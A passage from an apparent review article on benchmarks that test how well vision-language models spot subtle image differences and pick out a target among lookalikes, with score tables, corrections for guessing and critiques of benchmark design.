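The two correlations are weak evidence on their own. With only 13 points, a true correlation of about 0.5 could still produce a result near zero by chance. The correlations also compare different properties with each other. Within a single property, size clearly matters, as the drop from the easy to the hard column shows.

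Kim and colleagues found the same in *VLM-SubtleBench*, in controlled tests with simple coloured shapes. When they changed the brightness of one shape by 5%, GPT-4o did no better than guessing, but it scored above 70% when the change was about 25%. It almost always identified a shape that had disappeared from a scene with four or fewer objects, but its accuracy fell below 60% with more than 32 objects.

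The type of website made little difference in DiffSpot. Across 15 categories, the average share of changes found ranged from 18.2% on entertainment sites to 25.3% on portfolio sites.

### Four options instead of an open question

Models look far more capable on VDiff-Bench (Wan, Zheng and Chang, September 2026), which has 1,756 multiple-choice questions about 1,543 pairs of photographs, drawings and rendered scenes. Some pairs came from older datasets and children's puzzles, and the researchers made others by editing.

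Each question has four options: one real difference, two false ones and "There is no difference between the two images". For the photographs of the mug, the options might be that the handle moved from left to right, that the handle turned white, that the spoon moved, or that nothing changed. AI models drafted the false options by altering the true one, for example by applying the same change to a nearby object. A person then checked the false options.

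The ten kinds of change fall into three groups. Semantic changes affect what is in the scene, such as an object's position, colour or presence. Low-level changes affect how the whole picture looks, through added noise, smoothing, a colour tint or different lighting. Text changes affect written text. The table gives percentages for the first two groups only.

| Model | Overall | Semantic | Low-level | Chose "no difference" |
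|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.6 | 88.5 | 90.0 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.2 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.8 | 88.1 | 89.7 | 0.5 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision | 87.7 | 88.8 | 84.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 85.1 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 84.2 | 84.1 | 82.8 | 5.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 67.3 | 82.0 | 40.7 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 67.3 | 57.5 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.0 | 70.6 | 33.3 | 24.8 |
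| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.9 | 69.7 | 16.0 | 36.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 35.8 | 52.5 | 8.7 | 43.1 |

Grok 4.3 did nearly as well as the leading models on semantic changes, but it noticed added noise in only 5.3% of pairs, while five other models scored 100%. It chose "no difference" for 79.3% of the noise questions. Wan and colleagues suggest that its training data, training objectives or image encoding could be the cause, but they didn't test any of these. Another possibility is that software shrinks or compresses the images before Grok receives them. Random noise varies from pixel to pixel, so averaging neighbouring pixels would remove much of it.

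Random guessing on VDiff-Bench gives 25%, but the lowest scores are better compared with 33.3%, because every pair differs and a guesser who knows this can ignore "no difference". A program given only the capital letters and punctuation of the options, and no images, scored 38.2%, more than LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored with the images. On questions about objects that appear or vanish, the program scored 61.2%, almost the same as GPT-5.4 (61.7%). This doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 relied on punctuation, but its score on those questions is weak evidence that it detected the change.

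VDiff-Bench has no unchanged pairs, so it can't measure how often a model reports a difference that isn't there. A model that never picks "no difference" isn't penalized, and the prompt includes an instruction to pick the option that describes "a real difference". Kimi K2.5 scored within half a point of first place on VDiff-Bench, but in DiffSpot it reported changes in 12.8% of identical pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never chose "no difference", which could reflect accurate perception or a tendency to always pick a change.

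The three weaker models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, chose "no difference" on 51.3% to 80.9% of the low-level questions, although the prompt discouraged that answer. They evidently missed those changes altogether rather than confusing one change with another.

### Why the two formats give such different scores

Three models were tested on both DiffSpot and VDiff-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 40.7% of the changes in DiffSpot and answered 89.6% of the VDiff-Bench questions correctly. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.4% and 89.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 30.5% and 84.4%.

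Lucky guesses explain only a little of this. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest with a success rate $c$. Its score is then $p = k + (1-k)c$, which gives

$$k = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}.$$

With $c$ = 33.3%, Gemini's 89.6% corresponds to $k$ of about 84%, still more than twice its result in DiffSpot.

More importantly, the options narrow down where the model has to look. In an open test, the model has to search the whole image for a change and then describe it correctly. When one option mentions the mug's handle, the model only has to check the handle. It can also reach the right answer by ruling out the others. One VDiff-Bench question pairs a portrait with a smoothed copy, and a wrong option is that the woman's hair changed from blonde to light brown. A model that sees that the hair is the same can rule out that option even if it hasn't noticed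 the smoothing.

The two tests also use different images, so it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from the format. *VLM-SubtleBench* allows a closer comparison because Kim and colleagues tested the same models in both formats. The models answered multiple-choice questions and, for about a tenth of the test pairs, also described the differences in their own words. GPT-4o judged whether each description matched one written by a person.

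| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) | Free description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 77.8 | 61 | 43.0 |
| o3 | 75.7 | 57 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.4 | 39 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 61.6 | 32 | 25.2 |

The middle column is approximate because it applies the formula above with the benchmark's average chance level of 43.3%. The correction removes most of the gap between the two formats for GPT-4o and about half of it for GPT-5. Some of the remainder comes from the scoring, because the reference writer had to mention only one difference, so a model that correctly described another would have been marked wrong.

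*DiffCap-Bench*, also from May 2026, avoids that problem by scoring free descriptions against a full list of differences. To build the lists, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCap-Bench*, collected descriptions of 1,075 image pairs from three VLMs. Human experts then corrected them, removed invented items and added missing ones. The average pair has 6.25 differences. A judge model counts how many of the listed differences a description gets right ($N_r$), how many it mentions but gets wrong ($N_w$), and how many it invents ($N_h$). If the list has $L$ items, then

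$$\text{Recall} = \frac{N_r}{L}, \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{N_r}{N_r + N_w + N_h}, \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{N_h}{L}.$$

Suppose two pictures differ in six ways, and a model describes four of the differences correctly, describes one wrongly and invents two more. Its recall is 4/6 (67%), its precision is 4/7 (57%) and its hallucination rate is 2/6 (33%). Unlike DiffSpot, this method penalises invented differences even when the model also finds the real ones.

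Gemini 3 Pro did best, with a recall of 76.9% and a hallucination rate of 2.6%. Its lead may be slightly inflated, since it was one of the three models whose descriptions went into the lists, and the judge was an earlier Gemini model. Kimi K2.5 reported nonexistent differences far more often (37.7%), as it did in DiffSpot. When it reasoned first, the rate halved to 18.9% while recall stayed at about 72%. All the pairs differ, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model would report a change between identical images.

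Gemini 3 Pro's recall of 76.9% on *DiffCap-Bench* shows that open questions alone don't cause low scores. The differences in that benchmark are mostly things a person would mention, such as an added object or a new background, whereas DiffSpot's hard edits may amount to a pixel or two. DiffSpot's low scores therefore come both from having to search without hints and from how small the changes are. Separating the two effects would require turning DiffSpot's own pairs into multiple-choice questions.

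### How far models are from people

*VLM-SubtleBench*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, reports how well people do at the same task, unlike DiffSpot, VDiff-Bench and *DiffCap-Bench*. It has about 13,000 questions on ten types of difference, and people answered 100 questions of each type. The table shows the highest score, in percent, that any model reached on each type. The models are from 2024 and 2025.

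| Type | Typical question | Chance | People | Best model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | In which image is the horse further left? | 36.6 | 95 | 59.9 | 35 |
| Temporal | Which frame happened first? | 50.0 | 93 | 60.4 | 33 |
| Viewpoint | In which direction did the camera move? | 42.1 | 98 | 68.5 | 30 |
| Quantity | Which image has fewer strawberries? | 48.9 | 97 | 79.9 | 17 |
| Action | In which image is the person jumping? | 50.0 | 98 | 84.9 | 13 |
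| State | In which image is the apple peeled more? | 50.0 | 93 | 80.7 | 12 |
| Quality | Which image is less blurred or noisy? | 50.0 | 99 | 87.6 | 11 |
| Existence | What has disappeared? | 23.2 | 97 | 87.5 | 10 |
| Attribute | Which object changed colour or size? | 35.9 | 92 | 83.6 | 8 |
| Emotion | Which face shows a stronger emotion? | 50.0 | 93 | 93.1 | 0 |

The three largest gaps between models and people all involve movement. To tell which of two frames came first, a model may have to know that a boat cutting through water only moves forwards. To tell how the camera moved, it has to work out why everything in the scene shifted together. These questions require more than noticing a difference, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model missed the change. For colours, sizes and missing objects, the best models were within about ten points of people.

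Some of the images are industrial, aerial or medical. The aerial ones show the same place in different years. For the chest X-rays, the researchers reworded the clinical questions for laypeople, so "lung opacity progression" becomes "Which image shows whiter lungs?", a task still far from making a diagnosis. The best scores were 81.2% on industrial images (guessing gives 50%), 75.7% on aerial ones (26.9%) and 82.4% on medical ones (50%). There are no separate human scores for these areas.

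Kim and colleagues also gave GPT-5 extra copies of the images, with boxes around the regions where the most pixels differed. This raised its accuracy on missing or added objects from 75.4% to 86.5%, but lowered its accuracy on changed attributes from 72.9% to 71.1%. Knowing where to look evidently helps a model notice that something is gone, but not judge a small change in colour or size. Asking GPT-5 to describe the differences before answering did not help, because it often wrote that there was no difference and then relied on that description.

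Training helped more. After fine-tuning on 1,277 examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 59.4% to 69.5% on the benchmark and from 65.0% to 69.6% on a separate test of industrial defects. Its score on temporal questions rose only from 50.2% to 52.5%.

### Locating the change, and finding it in a large image

A model can describe a difference correctly without locating it exactly, or locate it without describing it correctly. *MinCU* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests both at once with 2,000 image pairs that each differ by a single edit. The edit replaces, adds, removes or moves an object, or changes an attribute or a count. The model has to describe the change, name the object and draw a box around it in both images.

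An answer counts as correct only if the object's name matches, the description is similar enough to the reference, and the box overlaps the correct one with a score of at least 0.5. The score is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size that share half their area score only 0.33, so the box has to be fairly precise.

The best off-the-shelf model, Qwen3-VL-30B, scored 51.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines recall and precision. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 42.9 and GPT-5.4 scored 19.6. These scores mostly reflect how well the models draw boxes, because the check on descriptions is lenient. Even a model with an overall score of 0.3 averaged 0.84 on descriptions, just below the 0.85 threshold. GPT-5.4's descriptions averaged 0.89, but its boxes were poor, so it may have detected many changes that it couldn't locate precisely. *MinCU* is more informative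 about the kinds of change. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.3 on objects but 26.3 on counts, where it has to find the one new apple among several identical ones.

Mu and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 more pairs made by the same process, and it reached 82.9. On 501 pairs of natural photographs it scored 32.5, up from 18.4 before training. Much of what it learned therefore seems specific to that kind of edited image.

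*DiCoBench* (Li and Peng, June 2026) makes the search harder by hiding the change in large photographs, with an average resolution of 1,895 pixels. The edit covers less than 5% of each photograph. The 765 questions have five options, the last of which is that there is no visible difference. Four of the eight tasks instead ask what two different scenes have in common, such as the same pocket knife. People scored 98.3% on average, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 58.1%.

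On the questions about differences, Gemini scored 89.5% when an object had been replaced or removed and 82.0% when an object had moved. It scored only 49.4% when an attribute such as colour had changed, and 28.0% when the change was a trace of an event, such as a new footprint on a beach. The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, which may have lowered their scores.

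*DiCoBench* also shows that a model can score well above zero without perceiving the images. On the hardest task, which asks which objects in two scenes belong together, such as a lock and a key, all eleven open models scored exactly 20.0%. Li and Peng report that these models nearly always answered that the scenes have nothing in common, so that option must be correct for about a fifth of the questions.

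Size was part of the difficulty. On a tenth of the questions, the researchers cropped the images by hand to the relevant regions, which raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy, and enlarging the crops to the original image size raised it further. The researchers also limited how long people could look, with two doctoral students at each limit. This narrowed the gap between the participants and Gemini 3 Pro, and the participants came close to a perfect score only without a time limit.

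## Finding one item among lookalikes: AMIGO and the effect of pool size and similarity

A spot-the-difference test gives a model two images to compare. A shopping assistant looking for one jacket among twenty similar ones has to make many more comparisons, and may first have to ask the customer which jacket they mean. *AMIGO* (Wang and Mahjoubfar, 2026) tests this situation with photographs of dresses.

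### A guessing game with dresses

AMIGO (Agentic Multi-Image Grounding Oracle Benchmark) is a game of twenty questions. The model receives a gallery of 6 to more than 40 dresses, in batches of five, and must identify the one the user secretly prefers. After the last batch, it may ask up to 20 yes/no questions, one per turn, before naming a dress by its number. A second AI system, the oracle, looks at a photograph of the preferred dress and answers "yes", "no" or "unsure". The oracle runs on Qwen3-VL-235B and can zoom in.

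The rules ban the easy questions. The model may not ask about colour, pattern, sleeve length, garment length or the number of pieces, or about the shoes, bag, background or person wearing the dress. That leaves details of construction, such as the neckline, the closures, the seams at the waist or a ruffled hem. The model also may not go through the gallery by number ("Is it the first dress?") or try one value of an attribute after another (V-neck, then square neck, then round neck). A question that breaks a rule uses up a turn and gets the reply "Skip". If the model asks 20 questions and never guesses, it loses.

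If each answer ruled out half of the remaining dresses, five questions would be enough to find one dress among 32, so twenty are plenty in principle. But few questions divide similar dresses so evenly. If nearly all of them have a fitted waist, asking about the waist will usually rule out only a few.

### Measuring similarity by shared attributes

Wang and Mahjoubfar started from 4,880 photographs in an online retailer's catalogue. The catalogue's labels were often missing or wrong, so language models first turned its terms into a standard list. Three VLMs then answered yes/no questions about every photograph ("Does the dress have a wrap-style front?"), and a weighted vote determined each label. The researchers checked some labels by hand.

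If $\mathrm{Attr}(A)$ is the set of labels of the target dress $A$, the similarity of another dress $B$ is the share of those labels that $B$ also has:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(A,B) = \frac{|\mathrm{Attr}(A) \cap \mathrm{Attr}(B)|}{|\mathrm{Attr}(A)|}.$$

If the target has ten labels and another dress has eight of them, the similarity is 0.8, however many other labels the second dress has. If the second dress has 16 labels in total, the similarity calculated in the other direction is only 0.5. Every label counts equally, so a shared zip adds as much to the score as a shared silhouette.

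A gallery contains the target and dresses whose similarity reaches a threshold $\tau$. A higher threshold makes the distractors more alike, but it also leaves fewer of them. The mean gallery shrinks from 25.7 dresses at a threshold of 0.3 to 7.1 at 0.8, and the chance level rises from 4.2% to 14.5%. (The chance level is the average of $1/N$ over galleries of different sizes $N$, so it differs slightly from one divided by the mean size.)

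### Accuracy and verified accuracy

The main run tested five open models on 770 galleries at each threshold up to 0.6 and on 587 at 0.8. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of games in which the model named the right dress. The second is verified accuracy, which also requires that the model's own questions point to that dress.

| | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.8 |
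|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gallery size | 25.7 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 7.1 |
| Chance level | 4.2 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 14.5 |
| Gemma4-31B | 36.1 / 25.2 | 41.9 / 27.9 | 41.7 / 26.6 | 38.3 / 18.6 | 25.0 / 9.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 6.8 / 3.0 | 15.8 / 8.8 | 22.6 / 14.2 | 21.0 / 11.7 | 12.7 / 5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.6 / 7.4 | 12.7 / 10.8 | 12.1 / 8.4 | 13.1 / 8.3 | 10.2 / 2.9 |
| Step3-VL-10B | 3.6 / 1.3 | 7.4 / 2.7 | 10.5 / 6.4 | 14.2 / 6.4 | 19.0 / 7.6 |
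| Gemma4-12B | 6.9 / 4.9 | 7.5 / 4.9 | 7.4 / 4.4 | 9.1 / 5.7 | 7.8 / 2.7 |

The raw scores can't be compared across thresholds because the chance level rises from left to right. This rise accounts for most of Step3-VL-10B's apparent fivefold improvement. After the previous section's correction for guessing, its score goes from about −1% to 5%. Gemma4-31B, by far the best model, has corrected scores of about 33%, 38%, 37%, 32% and 12%. The game therefore got harder for it at the strictest threshold, even though the galleries were less than a third of their original size.

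At a threshold of 0.8, three of the five models scored below chance. Two of them often used all 20 questions without guessing, Qwen3.5-397B in 54.8% of games and Gemma4-12B in 55.3%. When they did guess, they were right about 23% and 17% of the time, respectively, slightly above chance. Qwen3-VL-235B always guessed and scored 12.7%, no better than picking at random.

To verify a correct guess, Wang and Mahjoubfar ask the model its own questions again about each dress in the gallery, in three different wordings. A dress drops out if all three answers to a question contradict the oracle. Otherwise, it gets a point multiplied by the fraction of answers that match the oracle's, or half a point if any answer is "unsure". For example, if the oracle said the target has a wrap front, a dress gets 1 point for "yes, yes, yes", 2/3 for "yes, yes, no" and 1/3 for "no, no, yes". The guess counts as verified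 only if the target ends with more points than every other dress.

The paper labels all other correct guesses "random-guess correct", which is too harsh. A model that narrows 25 dresses down to two and then picks the right one gets the same label as a model that asked nothing useful. Verified accuracy can also overstate performance, because the check relies on the model's own reading of the dresses, and the model may rule out a distractor by misreading it. Wang and Mahjoubfar therefore describe the check as a measure of consistency, not as proof that the model saw the dresses correctly.

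Correct guesses have weaker evidence behind them when the candidates are close lookalikes. About 70% of Gemma4-31B's correct guesses passed verification at a threshold of 0.3, but only 39% did at 0.8.

Most of these models ran without their reasoning modes because, in trials, the Qwen models often failed to stop reasoning. At the strictest threshold, Gemma4-31B did slightly worse with reasoning (22.4%) than without it (25.0%). Muse-Glimmer-30B, which reasons briefly by default, did best at that threshold (28.0%), although it often started asking questions before all the photographs had arrived.

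### When the oracle gives a wrong answer

Customers also make mistakes, so the researchers tested the effect of one false reply. They took each game that a model had won with verification, flipped one of the oracle's yes/no answers at random and let the model continue. A model that treated every reply as true would usually rule out the right dress. Averaged over the five thresholds, Gemma4-31B still found it in 59.1% of these games, Qwen3-VL-235B in 51.5%, Qwen3.5-397B in 37.4%, Gemma4-12B in 33.8% and Step3-VL-10B in 29.9%.

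These recovery rates don't rank the models cleanly, because each model replayed only the games it had won. At a threshold of 0.3, Step3-VL-10B had about ten such games, and its recovery rate was 18.0%, with a standard deviation of 14.8 points over five repetitions.

The ordinary games probably contain some wrong answers as well. A fashion expert checked 500 of the oracle's answers and agreed with 95.2% of them. If the disagreements are independent, about 29% of games with seven answers would include at least one that the expert would dispute. Some of the losses in the main results may therefore be due to errors in the oracle's answers.

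### Seeing, asking and following the rules

AMIGO tests several skills at once, and a failed game doesn't show which one was lacking. In one game with seven dresses, Qwen3.5-397B established that the target had a smocked bodice, a side slit and a fitted waist. It wasted ten of its 20 turns on banned or repeated questions and never named a dress. In another game, with 35 dresses, Qwen3-VL-235B asked questions while the photographs were still arriving, asked one valid question afterwards and guessed wrong. Neither failure shows whether the model could see a side slit. Across all games, 42% to 54% of Gemma4-12B's turns broke a rule, compared with 10% to 13% of Gemma4-31B's, so some of the gap between them comes from rule-following.

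Qwen3-VL-235B also has too many roles. It had the largest vote when the VLMs labelled the attributes, powers the oracle, and plays the game. If it can't see some detail, the labels and the oracle's answers will tend to miss it too, and other models that do see it get no credit. This could favour Qwen3-VL-235B as a player, although Gemma4-31B beat it easily. The expert's agreement with the oracle reduces the concern about the answers, but not about the labels that determine which dresses share a gallery, which were only partly checked.

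Some galleries may be unsolvable under the rules, because no permitted question can separate two dresses that differ only in colour. The study also had no human players, so it is hard to say what a good score would be.

Giving the model a good description of the target and letting it pick immediately can separate its ability to see from its ability to ask questions. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (Wang and Rambow, 2026) tested eight models this way. The candidates were 13 dogs, two sets of baskets (13 and 18) and 12 tangrams, which are abstract figures made of geometric pieces. In earlier studies, people had described these items to a partner who had to find them. Here, the model took the partner's place and GPT-5.4 played the person who knew the target.

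There were four conditions. In one, the model received a full human description and had to choose without asking questions. In the other three it could ask questions, starting from the full description, one deliberately vague attribute or no description. With no description, it received only "yes", "no" or "unclear" in reply, as in AMIGO. The table shows the percentage of targets that each model found.

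| Model | Full description, no questions | Full description, questions allowed | Vague description, questions allowed | No description, yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.8 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 37.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 71.4 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0 | 60.0 | 58.4 | 26.4 |
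| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.8 | 50.5 | 44.0 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 47.9 | 49.0 | 37.1 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.6 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 21.6 |

Guessing gives between 5.6% and 8.3%, so all the models could use the descriptions to some extent. But GPT-5.5 missed a third of the targets even with a full description, and its accuracy fell by only six more points when it had to ask for everything. Most of its errors therefore come from matching words to pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched descriptions well but lost 31 points when it had to obtain the information itself. Gemma-4-31B, the best model in AMIGO's main run, made many matching errors and also lost many points when it had to ask.

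When GPT-5.4 could not ask questions, more reasoning did not help it match the tangrams. It found 50.6% of the targets without reasoning and 48.8% with a high reasoning setting. When it could ask questions, the same change raised its score from 52.4% to 61.3%.

People found roughly 97% of the targets, judging by the published gaps. That figure overstates human accuracy because Wang and Rambow, who wanted good descriptions, kept only conversations in which the pair had done well. Their conditions also don't isolate every skill. A model that starts from nothing has to choose useful questions, remember the answers and combine them, and each yes or no gives it less information than a sentence of description would.

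### The arithmetic of pool size

AMIGO's threshold changes the number of candidates and their similarity together. To see what the number alone would do, suppose a model compares the target with each distractor separately and gets each comparison right with probability $q$. If the comparisons are independent, it finds the target among $N$ candidates with probability

$$P(N) = q^{\,N-1}.$$

A model that is right 98% of the time per distractor finds the target among 25 candidates about 62% of the time ($0.98^{24}$). If closer lookalikes reduce its accuracy to 95% per distractor but there are only seven candidates, it succeeds about 74% of the time ($0.95^{6}$). Its score rises by 12 points even though it is two and a half times as likely to get each comparison wrong. An AMIGO score that rises with the threshold may therefore reflect only the smaller number of candidates.

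The comparisons aren't independent, as pure guessing shows. A model that guesses picks the target over any given distractor half the time, so with 25 candidates the formula predicts a success rate of $0.5^{24}$, or about one in 17 million, but the real rate is one in 25. The comparisons are linked because they all involve the same target. If the model has encoded the target clearly, it will tend to pick it over every distractor, and if it has missed the decisive detail, it will tend to prefer several distractors to the target.

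To put this in symbols, let $t$ be how well the target matches the description on a particular trial, and let $F(t)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen distractor matches less well. Then

$$P(N) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[F(t)^{\,N-1}\right] \;\ge\; \left(\mathbb{E}[F(t)]\right)^{N-1} = q^{\,N-1},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over trials. (The inequality holds because raising to a power gives a curve that bends upwards.) The independence formula is therefore too pessimistic about large pools. The error can be huge. Imagine a model that sees the target clearly in 96% of trials and beats every distractor, and guesses blindly in the other 4%. It wins 98% of its comparisons, but among 25 candidates it succeeds about 96% of the time, not 62%.

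Conversely, working backwards from a pool score can overstate a model's accuracy on single comparisons. The formula converts a score of 62% among 25 candidates into 98% accuracy against each distractor. But a model that sees the target clearly in 60% of trials and guesses in the rest would also score about 62%, and it would get only 80% of single comparisons right.

One kind of unevenness has the opposite effect. The inequality assumes that the distractors are random draws of equal difficulty. In a fixed gallery, the model might always reject 23 distractors but choose the target over the last one, a near-twin, 52% of the time. Its average accuracy per distractor is again 98%, but it finds the target only 52% of the time.

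Image classification data can be used to check the formula. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave models photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and asked them to choose the right class name from a list. Each question has one image and the candidates are words, but the arithmetic is the same. The supplement reports results for the same 625 photographs with three distractors and with all 999. The last column of the table below shows the result of applying the independence formula to the first column of scores. All figures are percentages.

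| Model | 3 random names | 3 names with similar meaning | 3 names that a classifier confuses | All 999 names | All 999, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 95.9 | 90.7 | 74.7 | 28 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.3 | 93.1 | 85.8 | 64.2 | 11 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 99.6 | 92.7 | 83.7 | 63.7 | 30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 99.3 | 88.6 | 79.9 | 42.6 | 9 |

The formula predicts scores far below those of all four models, probably because the confusable names cluster around certain photographs. Qwen3-VL's scores are consistent with 64% of the photographs having no confusable name on the list and the rest having about six each. In that case, three random names would include a confusable one less than 1% of the time.

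The long list also brings problems that a short one doesn't. About one in ten of Qwen3-VL's answers was a name that wasn't on the list, and some of ImageNet's labels are wrong. With corrected labels, Qwen3-VL's score on the full list rises to 72.2%.

### More candidates

*Visual Haystacks* (Wu, Biamby and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, measured how VLMs perform as they receive more images. It asked yes-or-no questions such as "For the image with a truck, is there a dog?" about sets of up to 10,000 photographs, only one of which showed a truck. Guessing gives 50%. The distractors were ordinary photographs without a truck, not lookalikes, though some contained a dog, which could mislead a model that looked at the wrong photograph.

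| System | 1 image | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.4 | 76.0 | 71.9 | 68.6 | 62.8 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 73.3 | 68.2 | 65.4 | 59.7 | 55.3 |
| Object detector | 90.2 | 88.3 | 86.9 | 85.4 | 81.7 | 77.5 |

With 100 images, both VLMs were close to guessing. The object detector, a specialised program that finds named objects, examined each photograph separately, so its 13-point decline roughly shows how much accuracy falls just because more images create more chances for error. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell 31 points and GPT-4o fell 27, so much of their decline seems to come from handling many images at once. GPT-4o also did better with 100 images when the relevant photograph was in the first tenth of the set, scoring 75%, compared with between 52% and 60% when it was anywhere else.

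*Visual Haystacks* tested models from 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. But its results suggest that a low score on any test with a large pool may reflect trouble keeping track of many images, even if the model could easily tell any two of them apart. Testers can put the candidates into one numbered grid to reduce the number of images, as Wang and Rambow did, but each candidate may get fewer pixels as the grid grows.

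Small pools of closely matched candidates make it easier to compare models with people. *AppCon-Bench* (November 2026) tests how VLMs perceive the appearance of materials. Going from two candidates to three lowered accuracy, corrected for guessing, by similar amounts for human observers (0.085) and for Qwen3.8-27B, the best VLM in the comparison (0.099). This is weak evidence about pools of 25, where people can take their time and go back to compare.

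### Closer candidates

In the ImageNet results, replacing three random names with three that a classifier tends to confuse with the correct one lowered Qwen3-VL's score by 13.5 points, even though the list stayed the same length. The method of choosing hard distractors also matters. Kisel and colleagues first used a language model to find names with similar meanings. For "lens cap", it produced "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", but a shower cap is easy to tell from a lens cap in a photograph. Names taken from the errors of EVA-02, an image classifier, were harder for every model and lowered GPT-4o's score about twice as much as the names with similar meanings did.

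Classic experiments on human vision suggest that pool size and similarity also interact. People easily find a red shape among green ones, however many there are. They take longer as the display fills up when only a combination of properties sets the target apart, as with a red circle among red squares and green circles. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) repeated this with VLMs, using single images of 4 to 32 items. When one property set the target apart, every model was almost always right at every display size. When only a combination did, accuracy fell as the number of items grew, gently for a mid-tier model with reasoning and steeply for GPT-4o and o4-mini. People stayed at about 98% because they could look for longer.

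*I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) found the same for GPT-4o with a numeral 2 hidden among 5s. The model's accuracy fell as the number of distractors grew when the target shared features with them. Adding distractors that are easy to dismiss therefore does little harm, and a model's score on a large pool of random images is a poor guide to how it would do on a large pool of lookalikes.

Models can struggle to tell lookalikes apart even in small pools of photographs. *VLM2-Bench* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave models several photographs of the same object or person, mixed with distractors, and asked which ones belonged together. The object distractors shared some visible features with the target, such as colour, and the person distractors were the photographs of someone else that CLIP rated as most similar. With four answer options, guessing gives 25%. GPT-4o correctly answered 57.5%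 of the questions about objects and 47.0% of the questions about people, while human participants scored about 92% and 91%. Cropping the images to the objects helped GPT-4o, but cropping to the faces helped almost none of the models.

Wang and Rambow ran a harder version with faces, in which all 12 candidates showed the same person with different expressions. Five models found an average of 48.7% of the targets from a full description written by GPT-5.4, and 30.7% when they had to ask yes/no questions instead. Random guessing would find 8.3%. Pool size also explains little in their main experiment. GPT-5.5 trailed people by 20 points on the 18 baskets and by 58 points on the 12 tangrams when it couldn't ask questions. The tangrams are hard partly because people describe them in such different ways, so visual similarity doesn't fully explain the larger gap.

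Similarity is hard to measure. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), which studied how models learn an invented name for an object, relied on CLIP, as *VLM2-Bench* did. Qwen2-VL-7B used the new name 6% to 10% more often when the accompanying pool of images was random, or matched only by colour, than when CLIP had picked the most similar ones. The effect is modest, and CLIP scores barely reflect some of the differences that matter in fine-grained tests, so a pool with high CLIP similarity may still contain some easy distractors.

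Distractors can also be so similar to the target that they fit the question equally well, and a model that picks one has then made no mistake. *Back to the Question* (2026), which shows a relevant image alone or among distractors, tries to prevent this by having a VLM check that no distractor could answer the question. The check works only if that VLM can see the detail the question depends on.

With computer-generated scenes, researchers can control similarity without relying on a model's judgement. *4MT-VLM* (2026) shows a landscape with four peaks and asks which of four other pictures shows the same landscape, possibly from a different angle. Because the researchers know every scene's layout, they can calculate how far each distractor is from the target and choose distractors from a fixed range of distances. In the main set, the closest distractor is typically 6.8 metres from the target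 layout. They can move the distractors closer or further away while keeping the pool at four. Changing AMIGO's threshold doesn't allow this.

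## Matching and retrieval with one vector per image: from Winoground to CompoSET

A VLM can compare twenty dresses, but a retailer can't run it on a million photographs for every search. Image search engines therefore do most of the computation in advance. Many use a dual encoder such as CLIP, whose image encoder turns each photograph into a single stored vector. When a customer searches for "red plate", the text encoder turns the query into a vector, and the system ranks the photographs by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the query's. This is fast enough for huge collections, but one vector has to represent everything that a customer might later ask about a photograph.

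### Why the colours come loose

Suppose a text encoder simply added up the vectors of the main words in a caption. For "a red plate and a black chair", the sum would be

$$v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{plate}} + v_{\text{black}} + v_{\text{chair}} = v_{\text{black}} + v_{\text{plate}} + v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{chair}},$$

so "a black plate and a red chair" would have exactly the same vector. The vector would record that the scene contains something red, something black, a plate and a chair, but not which object has which colour. Researchers call the link between an object and its own properties binding.

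Real encoders do more than add vectors. Their attention layers let the vector for "plate" include information from "red" before the encoder condenses the sentence, so the final vector can preserve the pairing. But CLIP's training rarely rewards this, just as it rarely rewards encoding which side a mug's handle is on, because a batch almost never includes the same scene with the colours swapped.

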